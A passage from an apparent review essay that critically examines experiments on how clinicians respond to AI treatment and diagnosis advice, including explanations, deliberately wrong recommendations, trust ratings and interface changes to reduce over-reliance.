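The participants worked online through 17 cases based on five patient descriptions. Five cases came with no advice. In the other 12, a recommended drug appeared at the top of a list of five, and this recommendation was right in eight cases and wrong in four. The researchers wrote the advice themselves rather than using a model, but labeled each recommendation as coming from a different model so that participants would not form a general view of how accurate "the model" was.

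Five specialists in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1), and the researchers used the most common rating. Advice was wrong if the recommended drug was rated 0, as venlafaxine was for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. A participant's score for each case was the rating of the drug they chose.

The advice appeared either alone or with an explanation. A placebo explanation contained only a statement that the recommendations were based on patients' diagnostic codes. A feature explanation listed four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation. A rule explanation gave relevant prescribing rules, such as favoring sedating drugs for patients who can't sleep. Without any advice, participants scored 0.357 on average (95% interval 0.333 to 0.381). The table gives their scores with advice.

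| Display | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 0.394 (0.355 to 0.433) | 0.298 (0.250 to 0.345) |
| Placebo explanation | 0.357 (0.318 to 0.397) | 0.311 (0.262 to 0.359) |
| Feature explanation | 0.397 (0.356 to 0.437) | 0.262 (0.214 to 0.310) |
| Rule explanation | 0.390 (0.352 to 0.428) | 0.327 (0.277 to 0.376) |
| All displays | 0.384 (0.365 to 0.403) | 0.299 (0.275 to 0.322) |

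Wrong advice clearly lowered participants' scores, but the small gain from correct advice could be due to chance. Going by the averages alone, correct advice closed about 4% of the gap between participants' unaided score and a perfect score of 1, and wrong advice left them about 16% below their unaided score.

With right and wrong advice combined, the average was 0.356, almost exactly what participants had scored alone. The scores were this close because the researchers made two-thirds of the advice correct. Based on these averages, advice that is right about 68% of the time would leave scores unchanged. If clinicians responded the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, their average score would rise to about 0.376.

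The researchers emphasize that participants scored significantly lower with wrong advice and a feature explanation than with no advice. But that difference combines the effects of the advice and the explanation. Comparing with wrong advice alone isolates the explanation's effect, and the score was then 0.036 lower, which was not significant. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts this effect between a loss of 0.10 and a gain of 0.03. Scores were 0.03 higher with wrong advice and the rule explanation than with wrong advice alone, with an equally wide range. So none of the explanations reliably protected participants from wrong advice, but the experiment doesn't establish that feature explanations make its effect worse.

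The scores are also surprisingly low. Even without advice, the average choice fell below what the specialists considered fair. Participants may have had defensible reasons to disagree with the specialists, who were five academics from the northeastern United States. Some may not have tried hard, since the researchers recruited them through social media over two days and paid each a $20 gift card. The wrong advice was also milder than it sounds because the other four drugs on the list were reasonable options, and showing only a single bad drug might do more harm.

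Specialists do not agree on the best doses for treating sepsis. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, therefore measured only whether advice changed what doctors prescribed. They gave 86 intensive-care doctors, mostly British-style trainees and consultants with a median of 11 years' experience, 16 patient cases on a computer. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. The advice came from the AI Clinician, the model that Sivaraman and colleagues used in their think-aloud study.

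The first four cases were for practice. In the remaining 12, each doctor saw some patients' data alone, some with a plot of the doses other doctors had given similar patients, some with the model's recommended doses, and some with those doses plus a list of five patient characteristics as an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

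Fluid doses prescribed with the model's advice differed from those based on the data alone by an average of 90 mL an hour (standard deviation 83). With the advice and explanation, the average difference was 85 mL (standard deviation 60). Vasopressor doses differed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. With the plot of other doctors' doses, the differences were 70 mL for fluids and 0.04 micrograms for vasopressors, and neither was statistically significant.

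These averages ignore direction, so a dose 50 mL above the usual one counts the same as a dose 50 mL below it. Ordinary disagreement between doctors adds to the figures, so the advice alone probably didn't move doctors by a full 90 mL. The comparison between 90 and 85 mL is more useful, and it gives no sign that the explanation made the advice more persuasive. But Nagendran and colleagues give no interval for that difference, so a modest effect remains possible.

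The explanation was also weak. It listed the characteristics on which the patient most resembled the average member of her group in the model, so it didn't explain the dose, and neither did the feature chart in the think-aloud study. Some doctors said the listed characteristics made no physiological sense. Doctors spent about 83 seconds on a case with the explanation and 79 seconds with the advice alone, so they can't have studied the explanation for long.

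Unexpectedly, the advice made doctors' prescriptions more alike when the recommended dose was lower than their usual dose but more varied when it was higher, perhaps because some doctors raised their doses and others refused. A hospital using the model to make treatment more uniform could get the opposite result for patients whose recommended dose is higher than usual.

### Where doctors look when the advice is unsafe

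A doctor has to look at an explanation before it can help her catch an error. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while they treated a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. Thirty-eight doctors took part, but the eye-tracking equipment gave usable data for only half of them. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38.

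Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis. She examined the mannequin, read the chart and the monitor, and told a nurse, played by a researcher, what doses of fluid and vasopressor to give. A large screen then showed an AI recommendation with four explanations, and she could change her prescription. The explanations were:

- how much better the model rated its recommendation than the alternatives
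- how the model expected the doses to change the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five patient characteristics that mattered most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the model's training

The researchers invented the recommendations and showed each doctor four safe ones and two unsafe ones. Unsafe advice meant an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressors for a patient with infected heart valves and high blood pressure. Other intensive-care doctors tried the cases beforehand and agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

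Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe. Their eyes settled on it an average of 962 times (95% interval 861 to 1,063), compared with 704 times (593 to 814) when the advice was safe. The extra attention went mainly to the recommendation itself. Their eyes settled on the explanations an average of 94 times (77 to 111) when the advice was unsafe and 75 times (59 to 90) when it was safe. That difference was not significant, but Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect a difference reliably.

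Doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often when the advice was unsafe, but they had just read both and may have remembered enough.

Doctors whose eyes settled on the screen more often were not clearly less influenced by unsafe advice. However, the explanations had little chance to help, because the researchers showed the same ones whether a patient's recommendation was safe or unsafe. A doctor could at most notice that an explanation didn't fit the dose. Every doctor also saw all four explanations, so the experiment can't show how many would have rejected the unsafe advice without them.

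Doctors said they would stop a machine from automatically giving the recommended doses for 83% of unsafe recommendations (75% to 91%) and 29% of safe ones (21% to 37%). The summary of the paper by Festor and colleagues gives a rejection rate of 92% for unsafe advice, but this includes doctors who would have let the treatment go ahead and had asked for a senior opinion. The 29% for safe advice doesn't include such requests, so it isn't comparable with the 92%.

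Judging by the percentages, about 44 of the 107 recommendations that doctors would have stopped were safe. Some of this may be under-reliance, but a doctor could have good reason to prefer another dose even when the recommended one is safe.

Unsafe advice could also influence doctors who didn't follow it completely. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. However, the unsafe recommended doses were much farther from what doctors had first prescribed, and the weight of advice, which adjusts for this distance, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have limited the harm in a real hospital. In a further test, the nurse tried to change each doctor's decision about one unsafe recommendation,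 and two junior doctors let it go ahead as a result.

In the simulation, the explanations were in plain view on a 60-inch screen. In an ordinary computer system, clinicians may have to open them, and *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) suggests that they might rarely do so.

 

The antibiotic study enrolled 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals between April and August 2024. Each decided whether 12 patients on intravenous antibiotics could switch to tablets. For any given patient, some clinicians saw only the usual information, while others also saw advice from an AI system and from a tool based on guidelines. When AI explanations were available, clinicians opened them 9% of the time, or in about 23 of some 250 decisions if half the decisions came with advice. Clinicians who opened an explanation spent about a quarter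 of their time on that case viewing it.

For most patients, clinicians made similar decisions with and without the advice. The clearest exception was a patient for whom both the AI and the guideline tool recommended staying on the intravenous drug. The odds that a clinician would switch this patient were much lower with the advice (odds ratio 0.13, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.50). The published statistics are consistent with 15 of 21 clinicians switching the patient without the advice and 5 of 21 with it. This effect is large, but it comes from one patient, and the design can't separate the AI's influence from the guideline tool's.

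The researchers also report that clinicians recognized and ignored incorrect advice. Since the clinicians rarely opened the explanations, they must usually have relied on the patient's data and their own knowledge to recognize it.

### How far advice moves a decision

Cancer specialists changed their minds more often. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) studied the point partway through radiotherapy when a doctor can raise or lower the remaining dose based on the tumor's response. Nine clinicians each made this decision for eight past lung cancer patients, and eight clinicians each made it for nine past liver cancer patients, giving 72 decisions for each disease.

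The clinicians first chose a dose using the scans and treatment plan. They then saw a recommendation from a system called ARCliDS and chose again. The recommendation came with a chart of the trade-off between controlling the tumor and damaging healthy tissue at different doses, a display of the model's uncertainty, and plots showing where the patient stood among other patients.

After seeing this material, clinicians changed 57% of the lung decisions and 47% of the liver decisions. Treating the decisions as independent gives 95% intervals of roughly 45% to 68% and 36% to 59%, but the real uncertainty is larger because each clinician made several decisions. Two of the nine lung evaluators changed none of their decisions. Average doses mostly did not change significantly, partly because some clinicians raised doses and others lowered them.

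The farther the recommendation was from a clinician's first choice, the more she tended to move toward it (correlations of 0.53 for lung cancer and 0.60 for liver cancer). Some of this pattern could arise without any influence from the AI. Suppose a clinician would usually give 10 gray (the unit of radiation dose) per session but happens to enter 11 the first time. If the model recommends 9 and she reconsiders and returns to 10, she appears to have moved toward the advice. The study had no group that reconsidered its decisions without seeing the AI's recommendations, which would have shown how often this happens.

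Clinicians also agreed more with one another after seeing the advice. Shared advice can have this effect even when it is wrong, so the added agreement is welcome only if the recommendations were good. Niraula and colleagues had no standard for the right dose, so they couldn't tell which changes were improvements and which were mistakes. The charts always appeared with the recommendation, so their separate effect is also unknown.

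Choudhury and colleagues included deliberately wrong advice but did not test explanations. They recruited 68 participants through an online survey panel and did not check their credentials themselves. Each participant judged 21 short primary-care cases, which a language model drafted and a physician reviewed. Each case came with a diagnosis and a recommendation, which participants accepted or rejected. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were wrong for the case. After each decision, participants learned whether the advice had been right and won or lost points.

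Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or 50%, and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, or 16%. The rejections include 50 recommendations, some correct and some wrong, to which participants did not respond within the 45-second limit. Excluding these changes the rates to 52% and 13%. Choudhury and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these rates. If every decision were independent, the interval around 50% would run from about 46% to 54%, but the true interval is wider because each person judged 11 wrong recommendations.

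Participants could partly tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. Before learning the answer, they trusted wrong recommendations 0.77 points less on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.51 to 1.04). But they often accepted wrong recommendations despite trusting them less. In an exploratory analysis, the difference in trust was smaller on cases they found harder. If this result holds up, clinicians would be least able to recognize wrong recommendations on the cases where they most want help.

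The experiment can't show whether the advice caused participants' errors, because nobody recorded what they would have decided without it. Most participants were nurses judging diagnoses and recommendations together, so the 50% figure is a poor estimate of how often oncologists would accept a wrong treatment.

### Rated usefulness and actual influence

These experiments suggest that asking clinicians whether an explanation is useful, as designers often do, reveals little about how it affects treatment decisions. In the 2023 dosing experiment, trainee doctors rated the explanations 2.22 out of 5 for usefulness and senior doctors rated them 1.97. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not prescribe doses closer to the model's. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that such ratings are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations.

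That conclusion is probably right, but the lack of correlation is weaker evidence for it than it seems. A doctor who used an explanation to reject a bad recommendation would have good reason to call the explanation useful, yet her dose would be far from the model's. Because the researchers didn't label any advice as right or wrong, they couldn't distinguish her from a doctor who ignored the explanation. Doctors also gave only one rating, at the end, so the rating couldn't show that an explanation had helped with one patient and misled them about another.

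Nagendran and colleagues partly avoided this problem in the simulation by comparing ratings with where doctors looked, and again found no correlation. Doctors rated the explanations as a whole 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the past training cases only 1.4. Yet after allowing for how much of their view each explanation took up, they looked at the training cases more than at any other explanation. The training cases contained a lot of text, so doctors may have needed longer to read them. Like a rating, time spent looking at an explanation therefore doesn't prove that it helped.

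In the antidepressant experiment, participants rated wrong advice almost as helpful as correct advice, at 3.40 and 3.52 out of 5. The type of explanation made no significant difference to these ratings. Participants who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Yet greater familiarity went with higher ratings of helpfulness. The 5% is close to the 4% expected from picking at random among the 24 drugs, so some of these participants may not have been paying attention.

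Clinicians can also be unaware that advice has influenced them. Half of the participants in the antibiotic study disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions, although across all 12 patients the advice made switching less likely. Some of them may have been right, since the effect was concentrated in a few cases.

The radiotherapy study seems to be an exception, because clinicians' trust in a recommendation correlated with how closely their final dose matched it (0.59 for lung cancer and 0.70 for liver cancer). But they rated each recommendation right after deciding on it, so their trust may reflect only their agreement with it, as it seemed to among the Danish psychologists.

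### Why rejection rates differ, and what the displays add

Doctors in the simulation would have stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, while participants in the primary-care experiment, mostly nurses, rejected only half of the wrong ones. Several differences between the studies could explain this gap. The simulation used extreme doses, which are easier to recognize than plausible but wrong recommendations, and Festor and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the rejection rate. Its participants also specialized in the problem they were treating and had committed to a prescription before seeing the advice, whereas the primary-care participants saw the case and the advice together. Because of these differences, neither rate can serve as a general estimate of how often clinicians catch mistakes.

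Nor can the comparison show whether explanations made the difference. The table sets out which parts of the necessary comparison each experiment included.

| Treatment decision | Advice with and without an explanation | Advice known to be wrong | Decision recorded before the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sepsis doses, on a computer | Yes | No | No |
| Sepsis doses, in a simulated room | No | Yes | Yes |
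| Switching antibiotics | No | For some patients | No |
| Radiation dose | No | No | Yes |
| Primary care | No | Yes | No |

Only the antidepressant and computer-based sepsis experiments can show what an explanation adds to a recommendation, and neither found a measurable benefit. Both mainly tested lists of patient characteristics, so they provide little evidence about similar-patient displays, survival curves or warnings about unusual patients. An oncologist using DITTO would see several of these at once.

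Of the six experiments, only the antidepressant experiment directly tested whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong treatment advice, and it was too small to settle the question. Detecting a change as small as the 0.036 drop with feature explanations would require roughly 1,500 decisions on wrong advice for each display, about seven times as many as that experiment collected. The simulation would also have been too small, even if it had included a group that saw no explanations. Doctors already rejected so much of the unsafe advice that, with 76 unsafe cases split between two groups, the simulation could have reliably detected an improvement only if explanations had raised the rejection rate to nearly 100%.

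## Experiments on diagnosis and risk, where the right answer is known

Researchers who study diagnosis avoid much of the difficulty that limited the treatment experiments, because they can plant errors and score every answer without asking specialists to agree on the best choice. They also have more studies to compare. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 studies, including 88 on diagnosis and 26 on treatment. Samples can be larger too. One skin-disease study had 1,118 participants, about five times as many as the antidepressant experiment.

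But a known right answer helps only if researchers check whether clinicians' trust and decisions follow it, and most of them don't.

### What the reviews count

Five of the ten studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed reported that explanations raised clinicians' trust, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten. In two of the five, researchers asked clinicians whether explanations increased their trust. One surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan, and in the other, 70% of pathologists agreed that their trust had increased. People may say yes because explanations sound helpful, and their answers don't show whether trust rose more for right predictions than for wrong ones.

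*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) covers 45 studies and excludes any with fewer than 30 decision-makers. Of the 45, 33 measured clinicians' performance with the AI, 20 measured attitudes such as trust, and 18 measured what clinicians did with the advice, but only five measured all three. Without all three measures, a disappointing result is hard to explain. If good advice fails to improve diagnoses, clinicians may have distrusted all of it or followed it in the wrong cases, and those problems need different remedies.

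Thirteen of the 45 studies tested whether explanations changed performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In two of the five studies that found an improvement, explanations also made participants more likely to accept the AI's advice when it was wrong. An explanation can have both effects if the AI is usually right, as in the invented chemotherapy example, but the overall gain would shrink or disappear with a less accurate model. Jackson and colleagues report the same effect on wrong advice in the antidepressant experiment, although it was small enough to be due to chance.

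Trust and performance can also move in opposite directions, so a designer who measures only trust could keep explanations that harm performance or drop ones that improve it. In a study of 30 specialist optometrists, explanations raised trust but made performance worse. In the strep-throat study, explanations lowered clinicians' ratings of the AI but improved their performance.

Of the 140 studies reviewed by Strong and colleagues, 57 measured trust, 41 of them by asking participants to rate it. Only six used a calibration metric, which compares trust or reliance with whether the AI was right. Twenty-eight studies reported increases in trust, confidence or willingness to use the system. Eleven reported that trust was in line with the AI's competence, and ten reported over-reliance, under-reliance or similar problems. Because only six studies used a calibration metric, at least five of the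 11 favorable reports must rest on other evidence, such as better diagnoses or more agreement with the AI.

121 of the 140 studies reported a positive result. Strong and colleagues warn against reading this as a success rate, because the results they counted as positive include faster work and greater acceptance. A study that measured only acceptance could count as positive even if the system led clinicians to make more wrong diagnoses.

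*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications and excluded 84 that had no user study, another 39 that didn't evaluate the explanation, and 19 that used a simulated AI. The last exclusion makes sense for a review of how real explanation methods perform, but simulated advice is one of the easiest ways to introduce deliberate errors, and both the antidepressant experiment and the intensive-care simulation used it.

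### A biased model and annotated X-rays

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from systematically biased models. Hospital clinicians diagnosed patients in vignettes with help from standard and biased models, and saw the predictions with or without image explanations. According to Jackson and colleagues, the study had 418 participants, wrong advice lowered their performance, and explanations had no effect on it.

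Clinicians could miss systematic bias even with an explanation, which might be expected to show that the model depends on something it shouldn't. In the DITTO session, the chart made the group suspicious about race, but they confirmed the suspicion only by changing the patient's race and running the model again. An image explanation shows which parts of one picture influenced one prediction, so a clinician who sees a few patients, each with a different highlighted area, may never notice what the errors have in common. The finding of no effect doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it gives a hospital no reason to rely on image explanations to protect patients from a biased model.

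In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) showed doctors X-rays with and without annotations drawn on the image to explain the advice. Doctors can check this kind of explanation directly. The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who had no specialist training in radiology. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, annotations improved diagnostic accuracy among the non-radiologists (P = 0.042), but the effect among radiologists was not significant (P = 0.12).

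Those two P values don't establish that annotations help only non-specialists. If the effects were in the same direction and the experiment measured them about equally precisely, a test of the difference between them would give a P value of roughly 0.7. Other research doesn't settle the matter. In the studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, AI help of any kind benefited experts and non-experts about equally in nine cases, non-experts more in six and experts more in two.

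The two reviews disagree about whether trust rose in this experiment. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that annotations had little or no effect on trust, and no meaningful effect on participants' confidence in their own diagnoses. Jackson and colleagues list the experiment among those in which explanations raised trust or similar attitudes. They may have counted different questionnaire items. Either way, the disagreement is a reason to give little weight to counts of how many studies found a rise.

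The accuracy result is more useful. A doctor who sees a mark on an X-ray can look at that spot and judge whether anything is there, and Fok and Weld think an explanation is worthwhile when it allows this kind of check. However, the benefit that Gaube and colleagues name in their title came from correct advice. It shows that annotations can reduce under-reliance, but it isn't evidence that they help doctors reject wrong advice.

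### More reliance without more trust

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, measured trust and reliance separately and found different results for each. They recruited health workers online and analyzed the answers of 28, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant read two patients' histories and estimated each patient's chance of a heart attack in the near future. The AI then predicted a heart attack, and the participant could revise the estimate. For one patient, the screen showed only the prediction. For the other, it also showed an explanation, which colored the past diagnoses that had influenced the prediction, marked absent diagnoses that would have changed it, and summarized both in writing.

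The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it (P = 0.002). At least half of the participants therefore did not change their first estimate when they saw the prediction alone. The researchers treated the AI's prediction as 100%, so a participant who started at 40% and had the median weight with the explanation would have moved to about 59%.

Participants' trust ratings and changes in confidence hardly differed between the two displays (P = 0.881 and P = 0.869, respectively). Most participants were dissatisfied with the explanation. One doctor had expected it to make the decision easier but found the process "lengthy and arduous". Panigutti and colleagues interpret the higher weight of advice as implicit trust, but weight of advice measures reliance, and it rose while participants' stated trust hardly changed.

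The experiment can't show whether this extra reliance was appropriate, because it included only patients whose heart attacks the model had correctly predicted, so moving toward the prediction was always an improvement. If the explanation has the same effect when the prediction is wrong, it would increase over-reliance by just as much.

Panigutti and colleagues also calculated the weight of advice from the size of each change in a participant's estimate, ignoring its direction. A participant who starts at 60% and rises to 80% in response to a prediction of 100% scores 0.5. A participant who finds the explanation unconvincing and drops from 60% to 40% also scores 0.5. Some of the measured advice-taking could therefore be movement away from the advice. This seems unlikely to account for most of the difference, but the published medians can't rule it out.

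The result also conflicts with the dosing experiment in intensive care, where adding an explanation did not move doctors' prescriptions any further. Differences in expertise may partly explain this. Intensive-care doctors set these doses routinely, while most of the participants who estimated heart-attack risk were nurses. When shown only the prediction, participants less familiar with the task changed their estimates more (correlation −0.58). People with little basis for their own estimate have more reason to use one they are given, and may be less able to notice when it is wrong.

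### Predicting what will happen to a patient

Predictions of survival and disease progression resemble DITTO's charts more than X-ray readings do. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* describes a test with 20 physicians, ten of them lung cancer specialists. Each physician predicted whether ten real patients' cancer would come under control and how long each patient would live, first alone and then with a model's output and a chart of Shapley values.

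For control of the cancer, accuracy rose from 57% to 65% (P = 0.043), or about 16 more correct answers in 200. Sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom the physicians correctly identified) rose from 72% to 87%, while specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom they correctly identified) fell slightly. Sensitivity rose among both specialists and non-specialists. These results are encouraging because the physicians made predictions about real cancer patients whose outcomes were known. But they saw the model and the chart together, so the chart may have added nothing. They also judged each patient twice, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look, as it could have in the radiotherapy study.

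*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer system, AICare, with 16 clinicians in China. Thirteen worked in kidney medicine and predicted whether dialysis patients would die within a year. Three worked in obstetrics and estimated the risk of premature birth in pregnancies with more than one baby. The screen showed how the predicted risk had changed from visit to visit, which patient characteristics influenced it most, a comparison with other patients, and a summary and advice written by a language model. Each clinician judged five patients with AICare and five from an ordinary record. The researchers deliberately included patients for whom the model was wrong.

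With AICare, clinicians' confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale (P = 0.018), and they found the work less demanding. They rated their trust in the system at 5.18 out of 7. The researchers compared accuracy for eight clinicians at one hospital, who were right 72.5% of the time with AICare and 62.5% without it. That difference, four answers in 40, could easily be due to chance (P = 0.62). The model alone was right for 80% of the patients at that hospital.

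The gap between confidence and accuracy may be greater for junior staff. Their average confidence across all the hospitals rose from 3.00 to 3.69, while the three juniors in the accuracy comparison fell from 11 correct answers out of 15 to 9. The five seniors improved from 14 out of 25 to 20. None of these changes was statistically significant, and three juniors are far too few to show that AICare harms inexperienced clinicians. Still, a rise in confidence is not good news by itself, because accuracy may fall at the same time.

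Screen recordings of 12 clinicians suggest that seniors examined the displays more actively than juniors. Seniors hovered over points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for juniors, and moved more often between the patient's history and current results. Zhu and colleagues call this "adversarial verification". That may be right, but hovering over a chart doesn't show that a person doubts it, because a senior looking for support for her first impression would do the same.

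The interviews give clearer examples of clinicians finding mistakes. One chief physician noticed that the written summary had flagged digestive disease as a risk when the patient's record gave its value as zero, and said doctors could not trust conclusions that contradicted common sense. Another distrusted the model because it ranked highly a blood test that she thought shouldn't matter much for that patient. But a third participant, who usually watched albumin and potassium, said the model's emphasis on sodium and a hormone had "opened up my thinking". In each case, the clinician judged the explanation by whether it made medical sense. This will expose absurd mistakes, but a clinician could still accept a wrong prediction if the explanation for it is plausible.

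Zhu and colleagues conclude that clinicians built trust by checking the AI's evidence. They could have tested this, because they knew which predictions were wrong and asked clinicians how confident they were about each patient. If checking worked, confidence should have risen when the model was right and fallen, or at least risen less, when it was wrong. The main results don't include that comparison. They also compare the whole system with an ordinary record, so they can't show whether the explanations caused any of the changes.

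Chanda and colleagues (2024) also found that explanations raised trust and confidence among clinicians diagnosing melanoma. Without a comparison of right and wrong advice, it is hard to tell from such a rise whether clinicians' judgment improved.

### Language models that show their work

So far, access to a capable model has not been enough to improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though a system they can question in ordinary language might seem better suited to this kind of checking. Jackson and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with a chatbot did no better on a diagnostic reasoning task than physicians without it, even though the chatbot alone outperformed them. The physicians with the chatbot must have missed some of its correct answers, either by rejecting them or by not asking the right questions.

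Agentic systems are language models that use outside tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, while working on a problem, and show the user what the tools returned. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 model with and without its tools. They randomly assigned 315 cases from medical examinations and similar sources, 115 of them about treatment, to three physicians.

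The physicians preferred the agentic model's reasoning in 265 of the 315 cases (84%), and in 90% of the treatment cases. Their most common reason, given in 119 of the 265 cases, was that the model had cited literature or guidelines. But its final answers were correct in only 110 of the 315 cases (35%), so the physicians must have preferred its reasoning in at least 155 cases where its answer was wrong.

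The physicians were comparing this model with one that was right even less often, which makes the result less damning. But they were asked which model's professional competence they were willing to trust. If clinicians judge competence by reasoning and citations, a system can earn their trust while giving mostly wrong answers.

The physicians did much better when they judged the final answers. They ranked the answers of three models, the third being GPT-4o, an older model that answered without showing any reasoning, by how willing they would be to adopt them. The counts that Yan and colleagues report give the following picture:

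| | Agentic model | Same model without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 110 of 315 | about 70 of 315 |
| Correct answers ranked first | 95% | 47% |
| Wrong answers ranked first | 24% | 27% |

Physicians clearly trusted the agentic model more when it was correct. Yan and colleagues conclude that visible tool use reduces both over-reliance and the rejection of right answers, but the ranking is not enough evidence for that. Only one model could come first in each case, so if two models gave the right answer, the physician was counted as distrusting the one in second place. This may have happened often to the model without tools. A wrong answer ranked first may have been only the least bad of three, and the physician might still have refused to act on it. Nobody recorded what the physicians would have decided on their own.

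The scoring was also lenient. The models could list up to five answers, and another language model counted the response as correct if the right one was among them, so a physician given a "correct" response could still have to choose among five drugs.

Visible sources could help physicians check a treatment recommendation. In one case, a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. The model without tools recommended adenosine, the usual drug. The agentic model first considered adenosine too, then searched the guidelines, found that adenosine was unsafe for patients with asthma and recommended verapamil instead. A physician could check both the asthma and the guideline within a minute or two. Visible sources can also expose errors. Physicians rejected the agentic model's reasoning in 50 cases, 15 of them because it had misapplied evidence it had found.

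### What carries over to treatment recommendations

The finding most likely to carry over is that wrong advice makes clinicians' decisions worse. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, 13 studies analyzed right and wrong advice separately, and nine of them reported this, including the antidepressant experiment. The size of the harm doesn't carry over, because it depends on how obvious the errors are and how well clinicians would have done alone.

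The weak link between trust ratings and performance should also hold for treatment. It appeared in the experiments with optometrists and in those on sore throats and heart attacks, and in the dosing experiment doctors' ratings of explanations did not predict what they prescribed. Treatment researchers therefore have little reason to take a rise in trust as evidence that a display works.

The benefit of annotated X-rays is much less likely to transfer to treatment recommendations, because an oncologist has nothing to look at that shows whether chemotherapy will help. The closest equivalent in treatment is the asthma case, where a recorded fact and a published rule made the recommendation wrong. Explanations may well help clinicians catch such errors. They probably won't help as much when the patient is eligible for either treatment and the model has misjudged which is better.

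Experts' resistance to bad advice may not fully carry over to treatment decisions either. In two studies that Jackson and colleagues cite, experts were less likely than novices to follow incorrect advice. Radiologists can learn from biopsies and later scans which of their readings were wrong, but oncologists can't see how a patient would have done on the treatment they didn't choose. Experience may therefore give oncologists a less reliable sense of when a recommendation is mistaken.

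Better predictions don't guarantee better treatment choices. Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of surviving five years with or without chemotherapy. An oncologist estimates 60% with chemotherapy and 65% without it, so she doesn't give it, and the patient avoids the side effects. If she instead sees a model's prediction of 70% with chemotherapy and accepts it, her prediction for that option is now correct. But she compares it with her old estimate of 65% and gives chemotherapy, which doesn't improve the patient's chance of survival. The lung cancer and AICare experiments scored predictions of what would happen to a patient, so they couldn't have detected this mistake. Showing predictions for both options, as DITTO does, would help only if the model estimated both well.

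## Experiments on interface changes meant to reduce over-reliance

Adding an explanation has not reliably helped clinicians reject wrong advice, so some designers have changed when the advice appears or replaced it with something else. The best-controlled experiments on these changes mostly used lay people, who chose foods, priced houses or solved mazes. These tasks have right answers, so researchers can measure over-reliance and under-reliance directly. But the participants had much less relevant knowledge for judging the advice than an oncologist would have.

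### Deciding first, waiting or asking for the advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a decision so that the person has to think it through. Hospitals already do this with checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions with AI advice. In one, participants decided alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message said that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they had to click a button to see the advice. The researchers expected that without these interruptions, people would form a general impression of the AI and stop examining each explanation.

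The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. For comparison, some participants worked without the AI, and others saw its advice and explanation immediately. The table shows how participants did at picking the ingredient.

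| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing cut over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but participants still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. Their total score barely improved, apparently because they also rejected more of the AI's correct advice (bottom row). Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) describe the experiment the same way in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

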